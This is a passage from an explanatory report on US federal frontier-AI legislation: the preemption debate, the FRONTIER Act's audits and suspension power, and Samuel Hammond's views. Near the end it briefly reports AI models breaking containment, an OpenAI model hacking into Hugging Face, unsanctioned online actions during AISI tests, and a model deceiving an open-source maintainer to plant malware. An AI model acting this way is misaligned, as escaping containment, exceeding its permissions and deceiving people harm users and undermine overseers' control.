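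Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) considered the draft's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier models, but he thought the draft as written would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. The safety duties applied only to frontier developers, while the preemption clause covered any AI model. For three years, the draft would have blocked any state safety rules for training a small model on dangerous biological data, possibly with no federal rule to replace them.

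The ACLU warned that the draft could also block state privacy and antidiscrimination rules for AI developers. A commission of House Democrats refused to support it on the day it appeared, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups also opposed it. According to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), even Anthropic wanted the preemption clause read narrowly.

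### The FRONTIER Act and Hammond's support

The sponsors then turned the frontier safety part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Daniel King, a colleague of Hammond's, wrote in a Foundation for American Innovation newsletter that the bill would override new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The federal duties cover largely the same subjects, which partly answers Bullock's objection.

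Hammond endorsed this version. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he praised the bill for covering the handful of companies at the frontier through "a coherent federal standard" and leaving everyone else alone. He called it "light-touch". The statement is his clearest support for replacing state rules with federal ones, but it does not show whether he would have accepted the June draft's broader preemption.

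He particularly liked the IVOs, which he said made the framework "adaptive in a way static rules never could". In 2024 he had worried that a statute would fit the industry only as it existed when Congress wrote it. Under the new bill, auditors could change their tests as models changed, without waiting for Congress. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, the organisation that devised the IVO model, also supported audits, arguing that transparency laws still leave the public relying on what developers choose to reveal.

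But audits may be unreliable if developers can choose and pay their own auditors, because an IVO that fails too many models could lose customers. Protection from lawsuits would also weaken developers' incentive to be careful.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is much stronger than the testing and disclosure Hammond had recommended in 2024, though it is not a licensing requirement. "Light-touch" describes the bill's effect on most companies better than its effect on a lab under such an order.

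Others wanted to override state laws but asked for less in return. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that any federal framework had to preempt state law because a patchwork was costly and confusing. He later urged Congress to keep its own rules light. Hammond also wants a single standard, but in return he wants outside auditors to check the labs.

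### What has changed in Hammond's position

Hammond's basic position has hardly changed since 2024. The main difference is that he now supports a specific act of Congress with mandatory outside audits, whereas he earlier defended reporting rules under the Defense Production Act. His 2023 proposal also included such audits.

Hammond has become more worried about whether developers can control their models. In the 2025 interview he said the most powerful language models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years before, but warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, would bring new problems. OpenAI later disclosed the Hugging Face attack, two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. "It shouldn't have happened, full stop," Hammond wrote, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI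 Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

In August 2026 Hammond compared the state of AI alignment to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot had all reported models breaking containment. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented ten cases of models taking unsanctioned actions online during its tests. In one, Mythos tried to get malware into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainer.

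### Where the debate stood in December 2026

Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September. Obernolte and Trahan responded with a joint statement two days later, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Media* page. The accord cannot replace their bill, because a voluntary agreement cannot preempt state law and companies can abandon such commitments more easily than legal duties.

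The Congress elected in November may want stricter rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described two possible alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could join to restrain the technology companies and slow AI development, or pragmatists from both parties could focus on American leadership and faster adoption. The FRONTIER Act seems more likely to appeal to the pragmatists. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono expected the threat of a presidential veto to push any bill towards lighter rules.

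LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
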